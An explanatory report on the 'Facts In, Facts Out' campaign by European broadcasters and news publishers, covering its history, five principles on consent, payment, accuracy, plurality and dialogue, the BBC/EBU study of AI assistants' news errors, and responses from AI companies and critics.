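# The "Facts In, Facts Out" Campaign and What News Organisations Ask of AI Companies

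## What the campaign is and how it came about

"Facts In, Facts Out" is an international campaign about how artificial intelligence handles the news. Three media associations run it: the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA) and FIPP, originally a club of magazine publishers. The campaign addresses the companies behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which answer questions in their own words, often after searching the web. The associations want these companies to stop distorting news, use it only with the publisher's permission, show readers where a claim comes from, and be open about what they do with journalism. The slogan shortens a sentence from the organisers' statement, "If facts go in, facts must come out", which appears in DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025).

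### The three organisers

The EBU is an alliance of public service media, which are broadcasters with a public remit and usually public funding, such as the BBC, Germany's ARD and Finland's Yle. According to the EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025), it has 113 member organisations in 56 countries and 31 associates on other continents, with a combined audience of more than a billion people. WAN-IFRA represents the press. Its network includes 3,000 publishing companies and technology entrepreneurs, and 40 publishers' associations whose members publish 18,000 titles in 120 countries. Magazine publishers founded FIPP in France in 1925 to exchange ideas, and it now also admits other media owners and content creators.

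These bodies are funded in different ways. A public broadcaster mostly gives its journalism away, so it loses few sales to an AI-written summary. It does risk losing contact with its audience, and its reputation may suffer when an assistant attributes a false claim to it. Newspapers and magazines face the same risks, but they also sell subscriptions and advertising, so they lose income when a reader gets the answer without visiting their site. The *Financial Times* has reported a fall of 25% to 30% in readers arriving from search, which the foreword to the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) cites as a sign of how AI answers may be affecting publishers. Permission and payment therefore probably matter more to the alliance's commercial members than to its public ones.

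The public broadcasters also have their own request. In July 2026, at a side event of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the EBU asked that national AI frameworks recognise public service media as a "trust anchor", as reported in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). This recognition seems unlikely to benefit commercial magazines.

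### From Kraków to the launch

The campaign's history begins in February 2025, when the BBC published a test of four AI assistants on questions about the news. Its journalists found significant faults in more than half of the answers. On 5 May, at the World News Media Congress in Kraków, the EBU and WAN-IFRA announced five principles for AI developers under the title "News Integrity in the Age of AI". The principles cover consent, fair recognition, accuracy and attribution, plurality, and dialogue. FIPP, not yet an organiser, endorsed them, as did three broadcasting bodies: the North American Broadcasters Association, the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union and Alianza Informativa Latinoamericana, a group of 22 television stations in the Americas, the Caribbean and Spain.

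The BBC and the EBU then repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. The broadcasters collected the assistants' answers in late May and early June 2025, after the Kraków announcement. InPublishing's *News providers worldwide extend invitation to join FACTS IN : FACTS OUT*, part of the campaign's own publicity, describes the campaign as building on the study. That is fair for the demand for accuracy, but the demands for consent and fair recognition were already public when the larger test began and do not depend on its results.

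In September the two associations sharpened their tone. Liz Corbin, the EBU's director of news, and Vincent Peyrègne, WAN-IFRA's chief executive, wrote an opinion article, *World News Day*, for the industry's awareness day on 28 September. They called on AI leaders to "get a handle on this problem now" and warned that AI could destroy the public's ability to trust anything.

The EBU presented the study at its News Assembly in Naples on 22 October 2025. The headline figure, reported in the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), was that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, the study's term for a fault that materially affected an answer. DW, one of the participating broadcasters, reported the findings that day and already mentioned a joint campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out". WAN-IFRA lists the open invitation to join under 6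 November, about two weeks later.

Some accounts place all this in January 2026 because of an article that Alessandro Gisotti wrote for Vatican News, the Holy See's news service. Other Catholic outlets picked it up, and one copy, Catholic Sabah's *International media call for transparency from AI companies*, is dated 10 January 2026. Gisotti gives no launch date, and his quotations from Corbin and Peyrègne match those in the autumn announcement. But he describes the campaign in the present tense, so a reader who first learns of it there will naturally take it to be new. Catholic Connect's *International Media Demand AI Giants to Stop Twisting the News* (2026), a shorter version with the same date, opens as if the media groups had just spoken up.

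Gisotti's article also dates the BBC/EBU study to June 2025, four months before it was published, and Catholic Connect repeats the mistake. The error most likely comes from confusing the publication date with the weeks when the broadcasters gathered the answers. The article is also not independent of the EBU. Vatican Radio is a founding member, as Gisotti notes, and WorldDAB's *EBU* (2026) identifies Gisotti as the station's representative there and president of the EBU's Radio and Audio News Group.

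### What endorsers do, and how many there are

FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* asks media organisations to endorse the five principles, send in their logo, use the talking points on the campaign's website, share the BBC/EBU study with their contacts, seek dialogue with regulators and technology companies, and use the campaign's hashtag. It does not require them to block AI companies from their sites, or to refuse or end licensing deals, under which AI companies pay to use their content.

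The organisers want many endorsements, and Corbin has expressed the hope that AI companies will treat the problem as urgent "if enough organisations endorse" the campaign. The EBU announced in May 2025 that thousands of news media had joined, and The Star's *AI developers should counter misinformation and protect fact-based news* (2025) repeated the figure. That figure counts the members of the associations that signed, rather than newsrooms that each decided to join, and a local paper in a WAN-IFRA member association may never have heard of the principles. The autumn calls for endorsement give no total. The organisers have kept recruiting. The EBU devoted an episode of a podcast to the campaign, Eurovision News Spotlight's *Scraped and stripped*, and Radiodays Europe's *Facts In, Facts Out* describes a session at a radio industry conference where the audience was invited to endorse it. The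 breadth of the associations is well documented, but there is little evidence of how strongly their members support the campaign.

### How an assistant answers a news question

Facts pass through more stages in an AI product than the slogan suggests, and a fact can be lost at each of them. The stages are much the same across products, though the details differ.

A developer trains a language model, before anyone asks it a question, by adjusting it to very large amounts of text, including news articles. The model stores numerical settings that reflect patterns across all the text, rather than keeping the articles as a library would, so normally nobody can tell from an answer which article a statement came from. Training also stops at some date, and whatever happens afterwards is missing. When Radio France's testers asked "Who is the Pope?" in May 2025, they were told it was Francis, although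 he had died and Leo XIV had been pope for weeks. A month after Friedrich Merz took office as German chancellor, DW's testers were told that the chancellor was Olaf Scholz. Errors like these look like the result of old training data, but an old web page could produce the same answer, and outsiders often cannot tell which was the cause.

Some products search the web for nearly every question. In others, the model determines whether a question needs current information. If it doesn't search, its answer relies only on its training and may name last year's office-holder, with nothing in the wording to show that the answer is out of date.

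**Retrieval.** When the assistant does search, software turns the question into one or more queries and sends them to an index, a catalogue of web pages copied by programs called crawlers. The index returns a ranked list of pages. The list may omit the best report because the publisher blocks crawlers or has put the article behind a paywall. A rewritten copy may rank above the original, or the index may hold the morning's version of a story that changed by the afternoon. The list can also include material that isn't news, such as satire. In June 2025, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and the answer relied on a segment from a satirical radio show and presented it as fact.

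Whole pages are often too long to use, so the software usually picks out passages and adds them, with the question, to the text the model works from. The passages keep their original wording but may lose much of what surrounded them on the page, such as the date, the correction at the bottom, or the label that marks a piece as opinion or comedy.

The model then composes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, drawing on both the passages and its training. This involves paraphrasing, which can change the meaning. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the study, sorts the resulting errors into types, including invented facts, statements that depart from the source, events in the wrong order, false claims of cause and effect, and generalisations wider than the evidence. Text in quotation marks can also be inaccurate. In the Musk answer,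 the line Gemini attributed to the Radio France show differed from the broadcaster's transcript.

Finally, the assistant attaches its sources. In some designs, the model adds a reference marker beside a claim while writing the answer; in others, a separate program matches finished sentences to retrieved pages. Either way, the link can be wrong, and a link beside a sentence does not prove that the sentence came from that page. Gemini credited Radio France for the Musk material, but its link led to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer.

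Facts therefore reach an AI assistant both through training and through the pages it fetches, which affects what the campaign can reasonably ask. The assistant can give the address of a page it has just fetched, but a statement that comes from training usually has no single source to cite, however willing the company is. A publisher might also allow one of these uses of its articles and refuse the other.

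### How many people get news this way

The most widely cited figures on AI use for news come from the Digital News Report, a yearly survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. In 2025, the survey covered 48 countries, and 7% of respondents said they used AI assistants for news weekly, including 15% of those under 25. The overall figure rose to 10% in the 2026 edition, according to Advanced Television. The EBU cited this rise alongside a fall in overall trust in news to 37%, the lowest since 2015, though the two trends may have little to do with each other.

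Other surveys have produced different numbers, mostly because their questions and respondents differed. The *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, a second Reuters Institute survey by Felix Simon, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Richard Fletcher, covered only six countries. It put weekly use at 6%, close to the larger survey's figure, but at only 8% among people aged 18 to 24, about half the larger survey's figure for young people. The age brackets are nearly the same, so the choice of countries probably explains much of that gap.

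In the United States, a 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that about one adult in ten got news from AI chatbots. That is higher than the Digital News Report's 48-country average of 7%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The Digital News Report counts weekly use, whereas Pew counted people who said they got news this way "often" (2%) or "sometimes" (7%). Someone who asks a chatbot about an election once a month could reasonably choose "sometimes" but would usually be missed by a weekly count. Pew's percentages also refer to all adults, whereas the EBU describes the Digital News Report's 7% as a share of people who follow news online.

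All these figures also depend on people knowing they have used AI. Search engines such as Google now place AI-written summaries above ordinary results, and a person who reads one on the way to a news site may not think of it as getting news from an assistant. If a survey asks only about chatbots, it misses this reading, and the share of people who see AI-written accounts of the news is probably higher than 10%.

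## The campaign's case and its five principles

The organisers have made their case in pieces, across press releases, an opinion article and the foreword to the BBC/EBU study. Put together, the pieces form an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. A growing number of people get news from AI products rather than from the outlet that reported it.
2. These products often alter what the outlet reported, or credit the wrong source.
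3. Readers who come across such errors blame the outlet as well as the AI company.
4. Outlets therefore lose trust, and with it the means to pay for reporting.
5. Readers and publishers can't fix the errors, but the companies that build the products can.

So those companies must act.

The argument holds even if most people don't use AI for news, as long as a significant number do. In July 2026, Advanced Television reported remarks by Luis Jiménez, head of business development and partnerships at the EBU's Eurovision News. He said AI companies are inserting themselves between newsrooms and audiences, so people who use AI for news no longer see the bylines and editorial principles that make journalists accountable.

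The organisers base their claim of distortion mainly on the BBC/EBU study and its figure of 45%. Corbin and Peyrègne add that quietly altered journalism is arguably worse than glaring deepfakes, because its errors are subtle and plausible. They give no evidence for that ranking, but the study contains a good example of such an error. The Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator. ChatGPT answered that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, and cited SRF as the source. The SRF piece described the EU as reluctant to criticise Hungary. ChatGPT's statement sounds reasonable and may even be true, so few readers would suspect that it misrepresents what SRF reported.

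The outlet's name appears beside the error, and BBC polling suggests that readers hold the outlet partly responsible. Public broadcasters have a lot to lose because, according to the EBU and BBC, they are the most trusted news source in 30 of 33 European markets. Invented links can also do harm. Gemini gave testers at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK web addresses for NRK articles that had never existed, and NRK worried that readers would think it had removed coverage of polarising topics without explanation.

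Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director general, warned in the EBU's announcement of its study with the BBC that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all", which can put them off taking part in democracy. Barbara Massing, DW's director general, raised a financial concern in a statement on the study, warning that without proper attribution publishers lose the ability to produce good journalism.

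This is the least secure part of the argument. The organisers have good evidence that assistants make errors under outlets' names, but much weaker evidence that these errors have already reduced trust in those outlets. The loss of income also doesn't depend on errors. A reader who gets a flawless summary has less reason to visit the publisher's site than one who gets a muddled summary, so better accuracy could protect an outlet's reputation and still reduce visits to its site. The campaign therefore needs separate demands about permission and payment.

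The case for putting the duty on developers is stronger. Readers can't reasonably check answers themselves, because journalists in the BBC/EBU study reported that checking a single one could take several hours. Publishers can't edit what an assistant writes about them. The EBU and BBC concede that all news organisations make the same kinds of errors, but point out that newsrooms have procedures for acknowledging and correcting them. They want the same accountability for assistants.

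Corbin and Peyrègne anticipate the objection that AI saves people time and will get better. They answer that a mistake about the news matters more than one in a cake recipe, because people use news to decide how to vote. The EBU and BBC give a better answer, which is that people will probably trust assistants more as error rates fall, and a rare false statement about a health scare or a war could then do more damage. If that is right, the argument would still hold even if the 45% figure improved greatly. This reasoning also makes it hard to say when the companies would have done enough, and the EBU and BBC do not say what level of performance would be "good enough".

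### The five principles in two wordings

In May 2025 Eric Scherer, chair of the EBU's News Committee, proposed the principles in the foreword to the EBU's *Leading Newsrooms in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) as a code of good practice that the EBU would submit to the big AI platforms. That month the EBU announced them as principles for "a joint code of practice". By September, Corbin and Peyrègne were calling them "five clear requirements". In the November launch text, which FIPP also published, they are principles that AI developers "must respect".

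| Principle | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The originator must authorise any use in "Generative AI models and tools" | "No consent – no content": the originator must authorise any use in "AI tools" |
| Fair recognition | Companies must fairly recognise the value of "up-to-date, high-quality news content" used to benefit third parties | Companies must recognise the value of "trusted news content" that third parties use |
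| Accuracy, attribution, provenance | The original source must be "apparent and accessible to citizens" | The original source must be "visible and verifiable" |
| Plurality | Drawing on many news media "will deliver significant benefits for AI-driven tools" | AI systems "should reflect the diversity of the global news ecosystem" |
| Transparency and dialogue | "We invite technology companies to enter a formal dialogue" | Companies "must engage openly with media organisations" |

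The demands on consent, recognition and sources already contained the word "must" in May. The wording hardened mainly in the last two rows, where a passage promoting the benefits of plurality became a norm and an invitation became an obligation. But the organisers attached no deadline or penalty to the new "must", and named nobody to judge whether a company had complied.

### Consent

Many AI companies let publishers opt out by stating, often in a machine-readable file, that they don't want their content used. Under this system, a company may take anything the publisher hasn't forbidden. The campaign's principle requires the company to get the publisher's permission first.

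A company would have to get permission for each news article before training on it, and keep a record of that permission. This is harder with existing models, because a company can't simply remove an article from a trained model. It would have to train a new one or seek permission after the fact. Retrieval is easier, because the company can check for permission each time its software copies or fetches a page, and a publisher that changes its mind can expect the change to take effect fairly soon.

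The May wording, "models and tools", clearly covers both training and retrieval. Corbin and Peyrègne's September version of this demand mentioned only training. The November text refers only to "AI tools", which is vaguer about training. Because it omits the word "generative", it might also cover older kinds of AI, such as software that recommends articles. The organisers presumably still mean both training and retrieval.

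A publisher can partly check whether AI companies are retrieving its articles without permission by searching its server logs for unauthorised crawlers, though it will miss a crawler that disguises itself or copies the article from another site. It has no comparable way to check whether its articles were used for training, so it has to take the developer's word unless the developer discloses its training data or lets an auditor inspect it.

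It can also be unclear who the "originator" is. According to the EBU and BBC's toolkit, Perplexity credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for articles on the Myanmar earthquake that RTBF had taken almost entirely from news agencies. RTBF might not have had the right to give permission to use those articles.

### Fair recognition

The organisers appear to want payment, although they use the softer word "recognition". Corbin and Peyrègne wrote in September that AI companies must "compensate" the creators of journalism fairly, and Radiodays Europe, reporting on a session with EBU speakers, summarised the principle as "recognize and compensate". Neither official wording of the principle mentions money, so on a literal reading a prominent credit might be enough.

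The November text broadens the duty to cover any use of news by a third party, whereas the May text covered only use "to benefit third parties". A company could therefore no longer argue that it had earned nothing from the material. The change from "high-quality" to "trusted" is harder to interpret. It seems to move the test from the article to the outlet's reputation, which would favour established outlets over a new local site with excellent reporting.

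The principle applies to both training and retrieval, but the natural unit of payment differs. A company could pay a lump sum to train on an archive, and a fee each time its assistant uses an article to answer a question. The organisers propose no rate or formula, so an outsider cannot tell whether a given payment is fair. The best available sign is probably that the publisher accepted it when it could have refused.

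The right to refuse works well for a large publisher with a valuable archive. A small outlet may have the same right but lack the bargaining power to get a decent price. Corbin and Peyrègne single out local, regional and independent media as victims of scraping. A right to fair payment would help these outlets in a way that consent alone doesn't.

### Accuracy, attribution and provenance

The November principle has accuracy in its heading, but the sentence underneath deals only with sources. The May version did include the words "accuracy and attribution matter". Developers have to turn to the toolkit to find out what an accurate answer would look like. There the EBU and BBC ask for facts that are correct and up to date, causes and sequences of events in the right order, and quotations that match the source exactly. They also want sources for all the key claims, and each source must contain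 the specific information the assistant cites it for.

"Verifiable", in the November wording, is an improvement on "accessible", in the May wording. A company could no longer argue that a link is good enough if readers can open it but find nothing there that supports the claim. The addition of provenance, the record of where content came from and how it changed, also bears on cases like RTBF's, where the answer named the outlet that carried the report instead of the agency that wrote it.

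The word "accessible" was useful, though. The toolkit treats a link to a paywalled page as a fault because many readers can't check it. This is awkward for a campaign whose members include subscription newspapers and magazines, because an assistant could lose marks for correctly crediting one of their articles. The November wording leaves more room for such links, whether or not the organisers intended that.

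In practice this principle applies mostly to retrieval, where a company can check that the linked page supports the sentence before showing the answer. But the organisers want a visible source behind "any AI-generated content", which includes statements that come from training. For those, the assistant could search for a page that confirms the statement, tell the reader that it has no source, or leave the statement out. A page found afterwards would let the reader verify the statement, but it wouldn't strictly be the original source.

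This is the easiest of the five principles to test from outside the AI companies. Anyone can put questions to an assistant, open the links and compare its answers with the sources, as the 22 broadcasters did. The work is slow, and the organisers have not set a pass mark.

### Plurality and dialogue

Plurality depends on the mix of articles in the training data and, more visibly, on which outlets an assistant picks when it searches. A company could meet the principle by drawing on outlets of different sizes, countries, languages and political leanings. To check, a researcher could ask an assistant many questions and count the outlets it relies on. Counting links would be misleading because an answer may not refer to all of them. Perplexity, for example, attached 19 links to an answer for NRK about the Myanmar earthquake but referred to only three in the text.

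The count also needs a standard of comparison, and the organisers don't supply one. "The diversity of the global news ecosystem" could mean that every outlet gets an equal chance, or that each appears in proportion to its audience. Corbin and Peyrègne asked instead for AI tools to "amplify" independent, public interest journalism, which means favouring some outlets over others. The principle can also conflict with consent and payment, because a company that uses only publishers it has contracts with may satisfy them while leaving out most of the world's press.

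The principle on transparency and dialogue concerns how a company behaves towards the news industry, so it isn't specific to training or retrieval. Some companies may already comply with a loose reading of it. The EBU and BBC wrote in October 2025 that the EBU was talking to big technology companies on its members' behalf, and that members worked closely with many AI developers. The organisers want those talks to produce shared standards of safety, accuracy and transparency, and a published standard would be better proof of compliance than a list of meetings. The more concrete request in the study's foreword, that developers regularly publish their error rates for each language and market, would have made a stronger fifth principle.

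### What the slogan leaves out

The slogan "Facts In, Facts Out" describes only the principle on accuracy and attribution. A company could satisfy it by summarising a newspaper's articles accurately with correct links, even if it had copied them against the newspaper's wishes and paid nothing. A company with a generous contract would still fail it if it misquoted the newspaper every day.

The wording even takes it for granted that the facts go in, when under the consent principle the company would first have to ask.

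The slogan's focus on accuracy is easy to understand, because everyone who reads the news has an interest in it, while payment can look like a concern only for the industry. But a company that responded only to the slogan could fix its errors, announce that it had met the campaign's demand, and leave the commercial dispute unresolved.

### An invitation and an accusation

The organisers chose a friendly tone for the launch. In the statement that InPublishing carried, Peyrègne said the campaign was "not about blame" and called it an invitation to collaborate, and Corbin said it was "not about finger-pointing". But Corbin also blamed the AI industry, saying that AI was not yet a reliable source of news and that "the AI industry is not making that a priority". The claim about priorities is hard for outsiders to verify, because companies rarely publish the budgets and staffing figures that would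 support or contradict it. The foreword to the BBC/EBU study makes the same charge, but also acknowledges that the assistants had improved since the BBC's first test.

Elsewhere the organisers have been much harsher. In the May 2025 foreword, Scherer complained of "the plundering of the intellectual property of authors and the media" on the same page as the invitation to dialogue. In their September article, Corbin and Peyrègne called unauthorised scraping "theft" and the treatment of news "sabotage", then ended their list of demands with "Work with us". Eurovision News Spotlight used the phrase "global fight" in the title of its podcast episode on the campaign.

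The two tones probably reflect the members' position. Many use AI themselves, for tasks such as translation and detecting misinformation, and some hope for contracts with the companies they are criticising. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, said the BBC wanted these tools to succeed. An association that speaks for such members has good reason to keep talking to the companies, particularly when it cannot force them to act.

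Some in the industry doubt that the friendly approach is working. A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of *The New York Times*, told WAN-IFRA's World News Media Congress in June 2026 that the profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented", according to the Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger*. A month later, the EBU itself was asking for enforceable accountability from AI companies.

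## What AI companies and other critics answer

The four companies whose assistants the broadcasters tested have said little in public about the results, and none seems to have responded to "Facts In, Facts Out" by name. Their views are scattered across press statements, company blogs, court filings and appearances at industry events. Most of this material comes from OpenAI and Google, and very little from Microsoft or Perplexity.

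### Replies to the two studies

When the BBC published its first test in February 2025, OpenAI responded with two statements, which appear in Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy*. In one, it said it supported publishers by helping 300 million weekly ChatGPT users find good content through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution". In the other, it said it respected publishers' preferences about appearing in search, had worked with partners to make citations more accurate, and would keep improving its results. OpenAI didn't dispute the BBC's figures or explain the errors.

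Deborah Turness, then chief executive of BBC News, had asked the companies to go further and pull back their news summaries. Apple had done so after its software turned a BBC story into a false alert that Luigi Mangione, who was charged with murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. All four assistants were still answering news questions when the broadcasters tested them again that spring.

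Reuters asked the companies to comment on the larger study in October, but its report, *AI assistants make widespread errors about the news, new research shows*, contains only earlier statements. Google had said that it welcomed feedback on Gemini. OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were trying to reduce hallucinations, the false or misleading statements that models generate. Perplexity had said on its website that one "Deep Research" mode was 93.9% factually accurate. That score comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each, so it is weak evidence that an assistant can summarise a news report fairly or cite the right page.

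The nearest thing to a reply to the campaign came at events run by WAN-IFRA, one of its organisers. Varun Shetty, OpenAI's vice president of media partnerships, told the association's congress in June 2026 that speakers there had used "broad, generalisable brush strokes" and missed the progress OpenAI and publishers had made together (Tobitt, 2026, *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers*). He was apparently responding to Sulzberger's speech the day before rather than to the campaign. OpenAI has a friendlier relationship with WAN-IFRA than the campaign's language suggests. According to OpenAI (2026), it has supported the association's AI training programme since 2024, and more than 165 newsrooms have taken part.

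### Improvement, links and traffic

OpenAI promised to keep improving its search results, but it didn't make the stronger argument that the larger study's findings may be out of date. The answers in that study were over four months old on publication and are about 18 months old now. Products change a lot in that time, and the EBU and BBC reported progress in some areas. That is a good reason not to quote 45% as today's error rate, but a weaker reason to leave the matter to the companies, because outsiders can't tell whether a new version is better until somebody repeats the test. A company could support its claims of progress by publishing the error rates that the EBU and BBC have asked for.

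The companies also say that their products send readers to publishers. Reid (2025), who heads Google's search division, writes in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total unpaid clicks from Google Search to websites had stayed "relatively stable" over the year. "Quality clicks", where the user doesn't quickly go back to the results, had risen slightly. She argues that people who want the date of the next full moon may stop at the AI answer, but on other subjects the answer gives them an overview and they click to learn more. She says reports of dramatic falls in traffic are based on flawed methods, isolated examples or changes that happened before the AI features arrived.

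Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* pointed out that Google published no figures to support this. Reid also says that traffic is moving between sites, with forums, videos and podcasts among those gaining. Even if she is right that the total is steady, news publishers could still be losing readers, which would be consistent with the fall in search readers that the *Financial Times* reported.

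Shetty has been more candid about clicks. *OpenAI's 2026* (Arnould, 2026) describes a January 2026 webinar in which he called proper citation and as many links as possible "core non-negotiables", but conceded that people who see an answer are less likely to click than people who see only a link. By June he was telling publishers that traffic wasn't the "core value" of appearing in ChatGPT. He said publishers had told OpenAI that the visitors it sent could stay longer and were more likely to subscribe. Charles Read, co-founder of Blooloop, a trade publication about visitor attractions, told Press Gazette much the same about time spent on his site. These are anecdotes, though, and OpenAI had yet to give publishers the traffic data they were asking for in January.

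Most of the other benefits Shetty described were still only possibilities. ChatGPT might recognise a newspaper's subscribers through linked accounts, or sell subscriptions to people who often read the paper's articles. OpenAI had no plans to share advertising revenue, and in January Shetty said it wasn't considering paying publishers each time a crawler copies a page.

### The right to refuse

OpenAI responds to the demand for consent by saying that publishers already have control. A publisher can keep OpenAI's crawlers out with robots.txt, a file on its website that tells crawlers what they may copy. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for search and for training, so a newspaper can appear in ChatGPT's search results without letting the company train on its articles. Shetty argued that because publishers can opt out, OpenAI is under pressure to offer them a good reason not to.

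That is a real choice if crawlers obey the file. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that several chatbots seemed to ignore it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news*. British news chief executives and editors want the law to deal with crawlers that conceal what they are, and have asked the prime minister to back an AI transparency bill, Tobitt (2026) reports in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*.

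Google's version of the argument was weaker. Reid wrote in August 2025 that websites "always have control" over how Search includes their content. Press Gazette noted that publishers could keep their articles out of Gemini without affecting their place in Google Search. But they could not refuse AI search summaries separately, because the settings that limited those summaries also limited the previews in ordinary results. While considering a new control, Google warned in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that any change had to "avoid breaking Search".

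In June 2026 Google began testing a switch that takes a site out of its AI search features. Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* not to use that choice to rank the site elsewhere in Search. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) strongly influenced the timing by requiring effective controls in its *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). A publisher that uses the switch gets no visitors from the AI features, while Google can still answer from other sites. The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results* argues that opting out won't weaken Google and that most publishers have no alternative.

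### Law, facts and deals

The companies also deny that they need permission to train. The Star reported that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have told the US Copyright Office that training is fair use, the American doctrine that allows limited use of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. OpenAI (2024) added that the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Israel have laws that permit training, although the EU's general exception lets publishers reserve their rights. The company said it offered an opt-out because that was "the right thing to do", and that being a good citizen mattered more to it than its legal rights.

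OpenAI argues in court that a model learns from articles to do something new and doesn't replace them. In a brief of 23 October 2026, summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), it said its expert had found only 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The figure concerns copying, but the campaign's complaint about accuracy is nearly the opposite, that assistants change what the article said. Training a model not to repeat articles word for word will produce more paraphrasing, which is one way errors get in.

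A related argument is that nobody owns the news itself. Copyright protects a reporter's wording but not the facts, which is why one newspaper can report another's scoop. OpenAI argued early in the *New York Times* case that no publisher can monopolise facts. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to control every later mention of an event, but it doesn't settle whether a company may copy whole articles to extract the facts, because those copies include the protected wording.

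OpenAI also says that no single publisher matters much to its models, because news is a tiny part of the training data and any one outlet is a smaller part still. That may be true of each publisher, but it doesn't show how much a model would lose without any of them. The argument is also less convincing for retrieval, because an assistant needs somebody's recent reporting to describe this morning's events. OpenAI's talks with the *New York Times* before the lawsuit focused on displaying current articles in ChatGPT.

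OpenAI has signed many such contracts. Its partners include *The Washington Post*, News Corp, *The Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, *Le Monde* and Axel Springer, and OpenAI (2025) said its partners together provided content in more than 20 languages. On 18 November 2026, it announced an agreement with the owner of *Le Figaro* for summaries and excerpts with links to the articles. These deals show that large publishers and AI companies can agree on terms. But OpenAI can pay for current articles and private archives while still calling training on public web pages fair use, so the deals don't show that it thinks it has to ask before such training.

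### The open-web objection

Some opponents of a permission rule don't sell AI products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, and the Library Copyright Alliance, which represents library associations, both regard training as generally fair use. They worry that a rule aimed at OpenAI would also bind a university that studies millions of articles, an archive that preserves them, or a small developer that can't afford a legal department. In their view, large companies could buy the licences but others could not.

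This objection applies to the campaign's consent principle because the principle covers any use of news content in "AI tools", with no exception for research or archives. The organisers could add such an exception and still keep their claim against commercial assistants. The objection doesn't apply to the demands for accuracy and attribution, so a librarian could reject "No consent – no content" and still want ChatGPT to quote newspapers correctly.

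Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that OpenAI cited 20 outside briefs that back fair use. Several argue against the idea of market dilution, that large amounts of AI-written material can harm the market for the originals even when it copies none of them.

Creative Commons, which publishes free licences for sharing creative work, takes a position between the two sides. It worries that people who feel exploited by AI companies will stop sharing their work openly. In 2025 it proposed "CC signals", which would let holders of collections set conditions for machine reuse, such as giving credit or contributing something back. If Creative Commons is right, unlimited scraping can also close off information, because publishers respond by adding paywalls and blocking crawlers.

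The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, shares the fear of monopoly but draws the opposite conclusion. IPPR's *Revealed* says fair payment would help prevent big technology companies from monopolising AI, and calls on the CMA to stop Google from using its dominance to get publishers' content for free. Payment could spread power more widely if small developers can afford licences, but if only Google and a few rivals can, the digital-rights groups have the better argument.

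### Would the money help?

The Tow Center's researchers agree with the campaign that assistants cite news badly, but they are more sceptical about money from technology companies. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero*, which draws on research the centre began in 2015, describes earlier support from platforms as inadequate, sporadic and tied to conditions. It argues that the most promising ideas came from newsrooms that protected themselves from the platforms' business models, for instance by becoming nonprofits or reaching readers through newsletters and podcasts. By that reasoning, publishers that come to rely on AI licences may be repeating the mistake of depending on technology companies for money. Payment may not ensure accuracy either, since the centre found that a licensing deal did not guarantee correct citation.

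Another doubt concerns the headline figure of 45%, which counts answers with serious sourcing faults as well as those with false statements. The study found significant accuracy problems in only 20% of answers, so a critic can accept its findings and still object to the claim that AI gets the news wrong almost half the time.

Journalists have their own reasons to doubt that deals will help them. In *Business Insider's owner signed a huge OpenAI deal*, Deck (2024) reports that ChatGPT failed to credit Business Insider's biggest scoops even though the site's owner, Axel Springer, had an agreement with OpenAI. The staff union wrote to management that it was "deeply worried" OpenAI might be "downplaying rather than elevating our works". The campaign's principles offer reporters little protection here because they don't specify how much of any payment should go to the people who wrote the articles.

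Small publishers may never get a deal, even if their reporting is excellent. At the June congress, Ezra Eeman, who leads WAN-IFRA's work on AI in media, told Shetty that most of the publishers in the room had none. Shetty replied that OpenAI had started with its priority markets, looking for "at least a few trusted quality publishers" in each, and now wanted partners interested in using its technology throughout their organisations. He acknowledged that this probably described many of the people listening, but said OpenAI had to be pragmatic.

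Publishers without a deal might also be less visible. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*, reports that publishers with OpenAI deals averaged 10.2 ChatGPT citations per page, compared with 6.9 for those without. The deals may not be the cause of this difference, because OpenAI chose well-known publishers that ChatGPT might have cited often anyway. Google's and Perplexity's partners had no comparable advantage on those companies' own products.

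Shetty expects personalisation to help smaller outlets. He said in January that an assistant that showed everybody the same publishers wouldn't be very personal, so ChatGPT should come to include more niche ones. That could work for a reader who already follows a specialist site, but it seems less likely to introduce someone to a local paper they have never heard of. Shetty also admitted that OpenAI was still learning what people mean by "local" when they search.

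### Where they disagree

- How often do assistants distort the news? The organisers rely on the BBC/EBU study. The companies have not answered with a comparable test of their own.
- Will the problem pass? OpenAI promises steady improvement, while the EBU and BBC fear that rarer errors could do more harm.
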